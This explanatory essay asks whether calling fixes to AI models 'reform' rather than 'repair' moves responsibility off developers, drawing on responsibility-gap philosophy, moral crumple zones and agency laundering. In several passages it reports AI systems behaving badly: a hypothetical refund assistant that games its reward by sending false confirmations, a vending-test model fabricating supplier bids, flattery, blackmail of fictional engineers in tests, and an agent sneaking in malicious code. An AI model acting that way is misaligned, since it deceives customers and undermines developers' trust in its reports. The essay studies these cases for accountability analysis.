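# Whether describing AI fixes as reforming the model shifts responsibility away from developers

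## Two ways to describe the correction of an AI model

An AI model is a computer program that gets most of its behaviour from training and only a little from rules that a programmer wrote. When a model causes harm, the organisation that trained it usually changes it and announces the change. The organisation may say that the model did something wrong and has improved, for example that it deceived people and has learned to be honest. Or it may say that it fixed a fault in its product, for example that it had rewarded the wrong thing in training and has changed the reward. The engineering work may be identical in both cases. Critics of the first description think that it moves responsibility from the organisation to the model. Its defenders think that it reports a real learned tendency and need not excuse anyone.

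An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or nearly causes harm. The developer is the organisation that trains a model and can change it, and the deployer is the organisation that uses the model in a product or service. One company can be both. An online shop that rents a chatbot from an AI company is only a deployer, and it cannot change most of what made the chatbot behave as it does.

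### How a model gets its behaviour, and what a developer can change

Developers begin training a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, by having it predict what comes next in an enormous body of text and adjusting its weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to improve the predictions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, one of its language models, lists the training data as public web pages, non-public data from third parties, work by paid contractors, data from users who had opted in, and data that Anthropic generated itself.

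A second stage turns this text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company does this for ChatGPT. It first trains the model on examples of ideal responses, then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and an update to the weights makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals can represent correctness, helpfulness, safety, or whether users liked the answer. The scores don't specify what the developer wanted, so training strengthens whatever tends to raise them, including behavior nobody intended.

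OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a mostly harmless case in which the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins frequently. ChatGPT offered a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward signal meant to encourage it favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that the company audited. That personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. During training, creature words also rose at nearly the same relative rate in samples without the Nerdy instructions. OpenAI later found many of these words in the example responses it had used to train a newer model, GPT-5.5, which meant that output from one round of training had become training data for the next.

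Some of a model's behaviour comes from outside its weights. A developer or deployer can put instructions, called a system prompt, before every conversation. Filters are separate programs that check the model's inputs or outputs and block some of them. Access limits determine who can use the model and what it can do, such as open a customer's account or move money.

Developers can change any of these after an incident, and *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, 2024) describes a toolkit for those who discover risks after releasing a model. The options differ a good deal in speed and depth. In April 2025 an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, made it flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI changed the system prompt on a Sunday night and on the Monday began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. Retraining, which changes a model's behaviour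 by changing its weights, is slower. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the source of the goblins. The company removed the reward signal and filtered its training data, but for GPT-5.5 in its coding tool it had to add an instruction, which suppressed the habit without changing the weights. It also published a command that removes the instruction, for users who want the goblins back.

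### Reform and repair

A reform description of a fix treats the model as a wrongdoer whose character or values the developer has corrected, while a repair description treats the model as a product whose defect the developer has removed.

Reform descriptions use agentive wording, which makes the AI system the doer of an action, as in "the model lied". Tech Policy Press' *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About AI* objects to the verb "lied" because lying requires an intent to communicate something. Reform descriptions also use anthropomorphism, which means attributing human characteristics to non-human things. But they go further than a statement like "the model lied", which describes only the incident. "The model has learned to be honest" describes the correction, and it suggests that the problem was inside the model and is now over.

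Some writers use the reform vocabulary seriously. *A Psychopathological Approach to Safety Engineering in AI and AGI* (2018) proposed "correctional training" for misbehaving AI agents, modelled on behavioural therapy, with changes to the reward signal as the counterpart of medication. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026), a legal proposal, would quarantine an "AI person" that has done serious harm and then put it on trial, and it likens retraining to the psychiatric treatment that courts can impose on humans. Lay people seem to have a milder version of the same intuition. Participants in *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (2020) did not believe that punishing a robot would deter it or give it what it deserved, but they thought it could learn from its mistakes. *A Trustworthiness-based Metaphysics of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) takes the repair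 view. It classes AI systems as artefacts and retraining as redesign, so the same change to a reward signal that the 2018 paper compares to medication would count as redesign.

Companies tend to mix the two descriptions. In the goblin post, OpenAI wrote that "our models began developing a strange habit" and later, "We unknowingly gave particularly high rewards for metaphors with creatures." *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) explains how Anthropic stopped its models from blackmailing fictional engineers in tests. It refers to "gaps in our safety training", which is the language of repair, and to teaching Claude the principles behind good behaviour, which is much closer to reform.

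### An invented example: the refunds that never went out

In this invented case, a developer trains a customer-service model that an online shop deploys. In training, the developer rewards the model for closed tickets, and a ticket counts as closed if the customer does not write back within two days. Many customers want refunds, which take several steps in the payment system and sometimes fail. Telling a customer that the refund has been issued takes one step, and the customer will then wait at least two days for the money before writing back. The scoring does not check the payment records, so the message earns the reward with or without the payment. Over many rounds of training, the model becomes increasingly likely to send the message without issuing the refund. After launch, thousands of the shop's customers receive confirmations of refunds that were never issued. The developer then makes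 the reward depend on the payment records, retrains the model and publishes a notice.

Something similar happened in a simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models, in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran a vending-machine business. The model promised a customer a $3.50 refund, then wavered in its written reasoning over whether to pay and leaned towards skipping it because "every dollar counts". Anthropic pointed to the simulation's instructions, which told the model to "do what it takes to maximize profits", but was not certain how much they had contributed. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports a later run in which a newer model fabricated supplier bids while reaching a record mean balance of $11,182. A person chose the instructions that put visible pressure on the model in the vending business, just as a person chose the reward that did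 so in the invented case.

The developer's notice could be a reform description:

> Our assistant was dishonest with some customers about their refunds. We have worked hard on its values since then. It now understands why honesty matters and has learned to tell customers the truth even when it is unwelcome.

Or it could be a repair description:

> We rewarded our assistant for closing tickets without checking whether the refunds went out, so it sent false confirmations. We now count a refund only when it appears in the payment record, and we have retrained the model on that basis.

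Readers of the first notice do not learn that somebody chose to reward the model for closed tickets, or that nobody compared the confirmations with the payments before launch. The notice also gives them nothing to check. An outsider can ask to see the new scoring rule, but it is hard to say what evidence would show that the model "understands".

The second notice also has a gap, which is easier to miss. The training rewarded whatever kept customers from writing back, and a made-up delivery date would do that just as well as a false refund message. "We now count a refund only when the payment record shows it" doesn't address made-up delivery dates. Kutasov and colleagues encountered this kind of problem in practice. Training on scenarios much like the failed test reduced misbehaviour on that test but not on separate audits, and they warn that such training may "narrowly fix the symptom". Whether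 models have general tendencies to deceive is an empirical question, but if this model has picked one up, the reform notice at least points the reader towards it.

Neither notice mentions paying the customers.

Repair wording also does not guarantee that anyone is named as responsible. "An issue affecting refund confirmations has been resolved" names nobody. OpenAI's post on sycophancy was much more open. It said that some expert testers had felt the new model was slightly off, that the company launched it anyway because users in a trial liked it, and that this was "the wrong call". A reform notice could be equally frank and say "we taught our assistant to lie by rewarding it for closed tickets". Either kind of description can therefore include the human decision or omit it, at least in principle. In practice, a text can present the model as a moral agent without naming any human decision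 behind the fault. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* discusses an apology signed "Grok", the name of xAI's chatbot, for output that had potentially broken US law on child sexual abuse material. The chatbot, not the company, produced the apology after a user asked it for a "heartfelt apology", and the text included an assurance that xAI was looking into the matter.

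### Four senses of responsibility

"Who is responsible for the missing refunds?" has at least four meanings. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates causal, role, legal and moral responsibility, a division that goes back to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. For the correction of AI models, the useful questions are who caused the harm, who deserves blame for it, who owes compensation, and who has a duty to prevent it from happening again.

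Causing is the loosest of these. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. The model's messages meet that definition, as do the reward, the missing check and the shop's decision to let the model answer customers unsupervised. Since a harm can have any number of causes in this sense, calling the model one of them doesn't make the others any less its causes.

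Porter and colleagues hold that a company can deserve blame, through the people in it, but that AI systems cannot, because they are not voluntary actors and "cannot choose not to act as they do". How much blame the developer deserves depends on what it knew. It deserves a lot if its staff had warned that rewarding closed tickets would encourage false confirmations, and less if the result would have surprised any competent team.

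Someone who did nothing wrong can still owe compensation. *What's my role?* (2024) notes that a person can be vicariously responsible (answerable for what someone else did) without having contributed to the harm. In the example, the shop owes its customers their money no matter who designed the reward, and it may or may not recover the cost from the developer.

Preventive responsibility is the duty to prevent a repeat, and it applies regardless of who is to blame for the first harm. In Hart's scheme, it is part of role responsibility. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022) summarises the Edinburgh Declaration on Responsibility for Responsible AI's version of it as "Whose duty was it (or is it) to do something about this?" In the refund case, the answer depends on what each party can do. Only the developer can change the reward and retrain the model, and the shop can hold back every confirmation until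 the payment record matches. The model has the task of handling refunds, but on the view of Porter and colleagues it has no duties. A company could accept blame and pay every customer in full, but another incident would still follow if it left the reward unchanged.

### The worry in four steps

Complaints about human-like wording for AI failures grew louder in 2026. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank, argues that responsibility looks more ambiguous when a system "decided" something than when a company configured, tested and deployed a model with known limitations. That August the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported that an AI agent in its tests had invented online identities to get malicious code into a software project. Ahmed (2026), in *‘Going rogue’*, called the talk of rogues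 and escapes that surrounded such incidents "convenient for the technology companies". The worry about reform descriptions is a longer argument than these complaints usually spell out:

1. Reform descriptions make people see the model as an agent.
2. People then hold the model responsible.
3. What people put on the model, they take off the developer.
4. A developer under less pressure prevents less.

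The argument needs every step, and none follows automatically from the one before. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) share the worry in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* and can imagine companies blaming failures on their AI "agent". But they also define an "agentic tool" as a system that pursues goals with some autonomy and carries no moral responsibility. A person who saw the model that way would stop after step 1.

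Step 3 assumes that responsibility is a fixed amount. That is wrong for causing a harm but roughly right for compensation, where a larger share for one party means a smaller share for the rest. On causation, participants in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) still held developers responsible when they gave the AI a leading role. On compensation, *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) examines who is assigned the AI's share of fault once mock jurors can no longer assign any to the AI. Step 4 is a claim about companies, so surveys of the public can't settle it.

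Defenders of the reform description reply that it is accurate, because training can give a model a learned disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way across many situations, and the fix changed it. They add that describing the model accurately excuses no one, since a model might be able to reason without being able to be held responsible, as *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?* suggests.

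## Responsibility gaps and whether learned behaviour leaves no one to answer for it

If a model can reason but cannot answer for what it does, somebody else has to, and the developer is the obvious candidate. Philosophers have argued for two decades over whether developers can be responsible for behaviour that a system learned. If they cannot, there is a responsibility gap, which is a harm for which it seems that someone should answer although no one meets the conditions for doing so. The dispute matters for describing fixes as reform because a notice that blames the model can shift responsibility away from the developer only if the developer was responsible in the first place.

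### Matthias on control and foresight

Matthias (2004) gave the problem its name in *The responsibility gap*. The argument there has five steps:

1. It is just to hold a person responsible only for what she controls. She must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives on the basis of them.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The operator answers while the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer answers when it does not.
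3. A learning machine acts on rules that its maker did not write, cannot read and cannot use to predict what it will do.
4. Often nobody can supervise the machine either, because it works too fast or has information that its operator lacks.
5. So nobody has enough control to be justly responsible for what it does.

A candle illustrates the second step. If it burns the house down in normal use, the owner is responsible for the fire, but if it explodes, the manufacturer is. Learning machines break this arrangement in everyday situations. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in its building and leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor during an important meeting. He also imagines a robot dog that learns that galloping saves battery power and runs into a child.

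Two facts support the third step. Neural networks are opaque, in that engineers can test them but cannot look up what they have learned. The lift and the dog also go on learning after the sale, so the manufacturer never delivered the machine that did the harm. Today's language models are still largely opaque, but developers usually finish training a model before they release it, and its weights then stay fixed until the next version. Its instructions may change, but the developer could normally have tested the same chatbot before it misled a customer.

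*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) applies the argument to current AI agents, on the grounds that users, developers and deployers all lack "complete control" of what the agents do. This standard is much stricter than Matthias's, which requires only enough control. Drivers on an icy road lack complete control of their cars, but they are still responsible for how fast they take a bend.

### Sparrow's weapon and Danaher's missing culprit

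In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, and asks who could be blamed. He argues that the programmers may not be at fault, since they may have warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong targets, and an autonomous system can make choices they neither predicted nor encouraged. A commanding officer is responsible for an artillery shell that lands off target, but Sparrow thinks it unfair to hold the officer responsible for a weapon that picks its own targets. Blaming the machine also fails in his view, because punishment has to make someone suffer and it is hard to see how a machine could. He compares such weapons to child soldiers, who are autonomous enough to escape their commanders' control but not mature enough to be responsible for what they do. He concludes that using these weapons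 would be wrong, because a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it.

Much of this rests on a principle about autonomy that is doubtful even for people. Sparrow writes that where an agent acts autonomously, "it is not possible to hold anyone else responsible for its actions". If that were true, critics of reform descriptions would have a very strong case, because making the model look more like an agent with its own ends would make the developer look less responsible. But suppose the online shop employed human clerks, paid them for each closed ticket and never checked the refunds. Both the clerks who sent false confirmations and the manager who designed the bonus would be to blame.

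Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argues that when a robot causes harm, it is easier to arrange compensation than to find someone who deserves punishment. The law can make companies pay without proof of fault, or an insurance fund can pay. But people who suffer harm also look for a culprit who deserves to suffer for it, which in Danaher's view requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence. A robot lacks the mental capacities for these. Its makers may not have intended or expected what it learned to do, and whatever blame remains is spread thinly over a large team.

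Danaher fears that people will then look for scapegoats, among programmers or among robots. He cites a study in which people held robots less responsible the less humanoid they were. He notes that manufacturers could exploit such quirks to avoid blame, which he calls "truly worrying" if they deserve it. A notice that a model has been reformed could also help developers avoid blame, and would be cheaper to produce than a humanoid body.

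### Four gaps instead of one

In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) argue that Matthias described only one of four gaps. The table applies their distinctions to the invented refund case.

| Gap | What is missing | How it could arise in the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame, because everyone involved has a legitimate excuse | No competent team could have expected the reward to produce false confirmations |
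| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain to one another what they did and why | Nobody at the developer or the shop can tell a customer why the message went out |
| Public accountability | A public body's explanation of its actions to citizens | It could not, unless a public body used the assistant |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability or motivation to carry out one's duty to prevent harm | The engineers think their job is to raise the number of closed tickets |

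Active responsibility includes preventive responsibility but also covers the first harm and the duty to do some good. In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) finds that current discussion focuses on who did something and, to some extent, on how they justify it, and less on the duty of care for a task.

All four gaps can arise without a machine that learns. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that bureaucracies and companies have long produced harms that many people contributed to a little and no one was clearly to blame for. A model adds an opaque component to an organisation that may already be opaque.

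### Where the replies attack

*Find the Gap* disputes the first of Matthias's steps. It argues that gaps in knowledge and control arise routinely among humans, who hold one another responsible anyway, and that this practice is justified because it helps to form responsible agents. Holding a developer responsible for something it only half controlled might similarly make the developer more careful. This argument will not satisfy someone who thinks that blame must be deserved before it can be useful, but it does suggest that Matthias's standard is stricter than the one most people apply.

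Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, argues that a system's unpredictability does not by itself excuse the person who deployed it. In his example, an engineer sends out a self-driving vehicle that she can neither control nor predict in detail, without trying to anticipate the risks. If it injures bystanders, she is plainly to blame, and the vehicle's autonomy does not excuse her. A gap can therefore open only where everyone took due care, and he challenges those who believe in gaps to say exactly when that happens. He also thinks such gaps would be fairly harmless, because careless people would still face blame and would still have a reason to be careful.

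Matthias had already conceded in a footnote part of this, that the lift's manufacturer might answer for selling such lifts without proper warnings. Danaher concedes less, since on his account ordinary negligence does not justify retribution. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci raise a more practical difficulty against Simpson and Müller, two philosophers who compare AI failures to the collapse of a well-built bridge. Engineers know roughly what reasonable care means for a bridge, but what it means for AI is still disputed. If engineers set that standard alone, they may honestly conclude that they did everything anyone could expect.

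Tigard rejects the conclusion that there is a responsibility gap. *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* summarises his argument as a dilemma. Either we can trace the harm to humans, who then answer for it, or we cannot, and the demand that someone answer is misplaced, so there is no gap in either case. The argument works reasonably well against a gap in blame, but it does not remove the gap Danaher describes, because people can want a culprit whether or not one exists. It also does not give anyone a duty to prevent the next harm. More controversially, Tigard suggests that some machines could bear some kinds of responsibility. That would place responsibility on the model itself, which is roughly what describing a fix as reform does.

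Himmelreich, another critic, offers a test. As Königs reports it, a gap exists only if no one is responsible for what a very simple agent did, although a human who had done the same thing would have been. The refund case meets the second condition, because a clerk who knowingly sent false confirmations would be responsible. Whether there is a gap then depends on whether the developer is responsible, and Himmelreich is among those who hold that careless use of an autonomous system is blameworthy. Königs objects that the test is underspecified, since one can imagine a clerk with an excuse as easily as one without.

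In *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) propose "shared responsibilization" as a solution to existing responsibility gaps around opaque medical systems, meaning that the people involved take responsibility on themselves. A developer could do this before launching a model by promising to answer for what the model does, whether or not the developer turns out to be at fault.

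### Foreseeing a message and foreseeing a kind of failure

How far Matthias's third step holds depends on what the developer has to foresee. Although nobody could have foreseen that the assistant would tell a particular customer that her money was on its way, anyone who examined the scoring could have foreseen this kind of failure, because false confirmations earned the same reward as true ones.

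Matthias dismisses this sort of foresight in another footnote. Knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best performance does not guarantee that a given lift will make no error, so he writes that it is "not a useful answer to the responsibility question". That seems right about who should have stopped the lift on the day of the meeting, but wrong about whether the manufacturer should have fitted an override button. Most duties of care apply even when nobody can predict who would be harmed. A restaurant, for example, has to refrigerate its chicken even though it cannot predict which customer would otherwise fall ill.

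*Operational Agency* (2026), a legal proposal, would treat a developer as having known anything its own system could have predicted. If the refund assistant could have described false confirmations when asked before launch how it might earn more reward, the developer could not credibly call them unforeseeable. The proposal treats a machine's sophistication as evidence against its makers, whereas Sparrow took it as a reason to excuse them. But the proposal may go too far, because a capable model can list thousands of possible failures, and after any accident somebody will find the relevant one on the list.

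### What the power to retrain shows

Under Matthias's criterion for control, a programmer who writes every line of older software is responsible for its errors because it is always possible to identify, isolate and fix them. The same is more or less true for systems that store their rules in readable symbols. Neural networks fail the criterion because nobody can read their rules.

Developers have since become able to correct networks without reading them. Matthias did not discuss a maker that retrains its machine after an accident, so what follows is an inference from his conditions and not a claim of his:

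1. Retraining made the harmful behaviour rarer, so the developer had some control over it.
2. The first incident showed the developer what kind of failure to expect.
3. So if the same kind of failure happens again, the developer had both control and foresight, and it is fair to hold it responsible.

Some real corrections fit this well. When OpenAI removed the reward signal that had led its models to mention goblins, this was close to finding and fixing a programmer's error. OpenAI did not need to understand the model's weights to roll back the flattering version of ChatGPT.

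The inference is much weaker for the first incident. The developer could have trained the model differently before launch, but it may have had no reason to, and Matthias's standard requires foresight as well as control. The developer's responsibility then depends on Königs's question of whether it took due care.

A developer that uses reform language to say it has corrected its model's values cannot consistently claim that the model's conduct was beyond its control. People who reform do much of the work themselves, but the refund assistant changed because its developer gave it a new scoring rule.

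### Three hard cases

Suppose the fix does not generalise, and the corrected refund assistant begins to invent delivery dates. Whether this is a new failure depends on whether the first is described as "false refund messages" or as "false statements that keep customers from writing back". Almost any harm is foreseeable if it is described broadly enough, so deciding whether the developer could have foreseen this one requires a rule for choosing the description. The cause is probably the best guide. The developer knew that it had rewarded the assistant when customers did not write back, and invented delivery dates earn that reward in the same way as invented refunds.

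This case also exposes a weakness in the inference, because a developer that has only suppressed one symptom, the risk that Kutasov and colleagues warn about, has not shown that it controls the tendency behind it. But developers who know of that warning have less excuse for assuming that a narrow fix will carry over. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also restrict or withdraw it at any time, so it cannot plead that it had no alternative. That doesn't make it culpable for everything that goes wrong while the model stays in service. As Danaher notes, we do not blame the makers of other useful devices for every misuse.

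Responsibility is harder to assign when a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then download, run and retrain the model. If a stranger retrains a copy to defraud people, the original developer cannot recall that copy, and retraining its own would not change the stranger's. The stranger now controls the copy, but the developer chose to publish the weights and could foresee misuse at that time, though perhaps not this particular misuse. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes related cases, such as an agent that keeps running after its owner has died, or one whose controllers hide behind shell companies or decentralised networks. When a shell company hides the controllers, there is still somebody who should answer, and investigators have to find them. The dead owner's agent comes closer to a true responsibility gap, unless some other party can still shut it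 down.

Matthias's argument is strongest for a new kind of harm, because there is no earlier incident to learn from. If the developer tested carefully and nobody in the field had reason to expect the harm, perhaps no one deserves blame. Matthias compares this to a Mars rover falling into a hole during a sandstorm, a loss that society absorbs.

It is less clear how often developers are really in this position. For example, OpenAI's expert testers had doubts about the flattering version of ChatGPT before its launch. People also seem not to accept ignorance as an excuse when a developer failed to look for problems. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, participants judged a developer that never ran evaluations much like one that ran them and ignored the results for profit. The excuse also stops working after the first incident, because that kind of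 harm is no longer new.

### Which gaps a reform description can widen

Describing a fix as reforming the model cannot change what the developer knew or controlled, so it does not affect the culpability gap. A careless developer deserves the same blame however its notice describes the fix. Readers may blame the developer less because of the description, but they would then be overlooking a culpable party, which is a different failure from there being no culpable party.

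Moral accountability is more exposed, because it consists of people explaining themselves. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci attribute this gap partly to a lack of incentives and occasions to do so, and a notice that replaces an explanation makes the lack worse. In *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem*, Tigard writes that a person who has been harmed expresses her anger to get recognition from the other party, perhaps with an apology and a change in behaviour. The reform notice in the refund case offers something like all of this on the model's behalf, by stating that the model was dishonest, understands this and has changed. A customer may well stop asking for an explanation before anyone has mentioned the reward for closed tickets.

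The public accountability gap concerns public bodies, so a notice published by a private shop does not affect it. The gap would be relevant if a benefits office had used the same model to tell claimants that their payments were on the way. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite private contractors who could not or would not explain why their systems for allocating welfare in some US states had failed. If an office merely passed on its contractor's reform notice, claimants would be no better informed.

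Describing a fix as reforming the model could make developers either less or more attentive to their active responsibility, the duty to prevent the next harm. The duty doesn't depend on the description, but the people who have it may fail to recognise it, like the manager in Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's paper who sincerely believes that minimising her product's harms is not her job. Engineers who think their model has learned to be honest may stop looking for false messages. But engineers who think they are dealing with a dishonest tendency, rather than just a faulty refund message, have a reason to check the delivery dates as well.

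## Moral crumple zones, scapegoats and agency laundering

People who overlook a culpable developer have often blamed someone else. Research on accidents with automated systems mostly covers cases where the blame falls on a person, usually the one nearest the controls. A notice that describes a fix as reforming the model puts the machine in that person's place, so perhaps only part of the research applies.

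### How operators end up with the blame

A car's crumple zone gives way in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that people can protect technology in a similar way. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame when an automated system they had little control over fails, which protects the system's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where part of a reactor core melted in 1979. Workers clearing a blocked pipe accidentally stopped the flow of cooling water, and a relief valve jammed open. Operators then shut off the emergency pumps because they thought the system had too much water. Newspapers blamed human error, and a presidential commission wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes. But they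 had no direct reading of the water level and had to infer it from a tank that stayed full. The plant's managers had also chosen to keep the reactor running even though the pipe had been causing trouble for weeks.

Air France Flight 447 crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked its airspeed sensors, the autopilot had handed control to the pilots, and one of them had pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. At the steepest angles the computer treated its readings as invalid and the stall warning stopped, so the warning started again whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. CNN's report focused on the pilots' loss of "cognitive control", a phrase from the official investigation. It didn't mention until its second half that Airbus had known about the icing problem and was replacing the sensors.

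Elish traces part of this to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over, so any failure after that can only be the pilot's.

In 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across the road. Federal investigators found that the car's software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and that Uber's system had switched off the manufacturer's automatic braking. Before these findings, the local police chief had told a reporter that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver may have been watching a video at the time, so she was hardly blameless. But Uber had given her the job of monitoring an automated system and taking over in an emergency, which people are known to do badly.

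Some accidents have no moral crumple zone. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses, and the lawsuits targeted its manufacturer even though technicians had been operating it. Elish points out that the machine had failed to work as designed, that the technicians could not have known this, and that the public learned of the accidents only after months of investigation had found the manufacturer at fault. A *New York Times* headline attributed one death to a "Computer Mistake", but the manufacturer was still held responsible. By then, however, the accidents had been investigated, whereas companies often announce that they have fixed an AI model before any investigation is complete.

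### What is left of the idea when the model takes the blame

In Elish's cases, an operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and also the designers and managers who act through it. As she notes, people who speak of "human error" rarely mean an error by the designers. Describing a fix as reforming the model also shields the designers and their company, but it does so by blaming the model instead of an operator.

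Two other parts of the idea still apply after the reversal. Blame goes to whatever was closest to the harm, largely regardless of how much control it had. The refund assistant sent the false confirmations, but it did not control what its developer rewarded. This can also happen without anyone planning it, because customers deal with a chatbot that writes in the first person long before they deal with anybody who trained it, if they ever do.

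The safety driver in Arizona could have gone to prison, though, whereas a model blamed for missing refunds loses nothing, at least on the usual view that it has no interests. Much of the injustice in Elish's cases is the treatment of the operator. When a model is blamed, there is no operator to mistreat, and the remaining complaint is that nobody questions the developer.

A company that describes a fix as reforming its model also admits that the technology was at fault, which is more than a company concedes when it blames its users. In the accident stories Elish discusses, the pilots took the blame instead of the technology, so the autopilot could stay as it was. A model described as "dishonest" has to change, and only its developer can retrain it.

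The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described the reverse in 1996, long before Elish coined her term. She listed blaming the computer as one of four barriers to accountability, and Elish builds on that list. The others were the large number of people involved in making software, the acceptance of bugs, and companies' habit of owning software without accepting liability for it. Nissenbaum thought that once people have found one explanation for an error, they tend to underestimate the part humans played. She compared blaming a computer to blaming the bullet in a shooting, which helped cause the death but intended nothing.

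Elish regards a moral crumple zone as "more than just the articulation of a scapegoat", because a system's design can steer blame towards the operator, as the certification rule for autopilots does. Nissenbaum's idea of a scapegoat is therefore a better fit for a notice that describes a fix as reforming the model, since whoever wrote the notice could have chosen different words. The crash of Flight 447 also involved the design of the stall warning, which different wording in news reports would not have improved.

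Friedman and Millett (1995) interviewed 29 male computer science students and found that 83% attributed decision-making or intentions to computers, but only 21% consistently held computers morally responsible for errors. Most of the students who saw agency in computers therefore did not consistently blame them. The sample was small and unrepresentative, and none of the students had talked to a modern chatbot.

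Hohenstein and Jung (2020), in *AI as a moral crumple zone*, tested whether an AI can take blame away from a person. They had students exchange phone messages with a stranger and gave each pair ten minutes to agree on a ranking of nine people for five places in a lifeboat. The stranger worked for the researchers and, in some conversations, refused to agree. Some students used WhatsApp. Others used Google Allo, an app that offered AI-written replies they could send with one tap. Afterwards the students divided responsibility for the outcome in percentages.

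When the conversation failed, students using WhatsApp gave their partner 83.5% of the responsibility on average, while those using Allo gave theirs 64%. The students' own share hardly differed between the apps, which leaves about 16% for the AI in Allo, or 7.5% after the researchers trimmed the most extreme answers. The AI had not contributed to the partner's stubbornness, since the partner never used the suggested replies. When the conversation succeeded, the AI got almost none of the credit.

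This is weaker evidence than it looks that a machine can serve as a crumple zone for a human. The percentages had to add up to 100 and only the Allo users could assign any to an AI, so any responsibility they gave the AI had to be taken from a person. This treats responsibility as a fixed amount, which is what critics of reform descriptions need to establish. The students also had no way to blame Google, which made the app. The comparison between failed conversations rests on 24 students per app.

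Hohenstein and Jung think the effect could help resolve conflicts within teams. Two colleagues may get on better if they blame the app for a misunderstanding. Blaming the app is harder to defend when it relieves the party that could fix the app of blame.

### Laundering agency

A company can blame its system, as Air Canada did when it tried to disown its chatbot's advice. *The Responsibilities of Agents* (Rubel, Castro and Pham, 2021) describes a subtler method called agency laundering, which means using a technology or process to hide one's own responsibility for an outcome. In its main example, the chair of a university department wants to abolish a subject without facing the anger of those who teach it. The chair appoints a committee of people known to want the same thing and, when the teachers complain, tells them the committee made the decision.

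In their definition, a person or organisation launders its agency if it meets five conditions:

1. It is morally responsible for some area of activity.
2. It makes sure that something else, such as a committee or an algorithm, is part of the cause of what happens there.
3. It presents this other thing, openly or by implication, as having morally relevant qualities such as neutrality or reliability.
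4. By doing so, it hides how much it caused itself.
5. As a result, it fails to account properly for events for which it is responsible.

Rubel and colleagues care most about the failure to account, because they think a responsible person owes others an explanation of her reasons. A chair who appoints the same committee because she sincerely believes in democratic decisions is not laundering her agency, even if she can predict the result. She gives the department her real reasons for delegating, which is the explanation she owes it.

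In 2017, journalists discovered that advertisers on Facebook could target users in a category called "Jew hater", which an algorithm had compiled from what users wrote in their profiles. Facebook's chief operating officer replied that the company had "never intended or anticipated" such a use. Rubel and colleagues consider this reply agency laundering. They accept that it was true but object that it directed attention to the algorithm and away from Facebook's reasons for letting the algorithm run with so little supervision.

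They also think a company can launder its agency by claiming a responsibility gap. If a manufacturer sells a learning toy without fully testing it, then says nobody could have predicted what the toy would learn, it hides its own decision to sell the toy. Matthias's robot dog would be an example if its maker had not fully tested it.

Describing a fix as reform nearly meets the third condition by itself, because it attributes values and understanding to the model. It meets the fourth only if the notice leaves out what the developer did.

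### The apology that xAI did not make

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly to users of Musk's social network X. According to Futurism, Musk announced on 24 December 2025 that X users could edit images with Grok, and within days many were using it to make sexualised pictures of women and girls. Defector reports that on 31 December Grok's account posted the apology for an image of two young girls that a user had requested.

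Tech Policy Press traces how this text became news. Reuters asked xAI for comment and received a stock reply, "legacy media lies". Its journalists then saw the apology, apparently took it for a fuller statement and included it in their story, which other outlets adapted. *The Guardian* reported that xAI "says it is working to improve systems", but xAI had issued no such statement. Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reports no official acknowledgement of the problem on the accounts of Grok, xAI, X's safety team or Musk.

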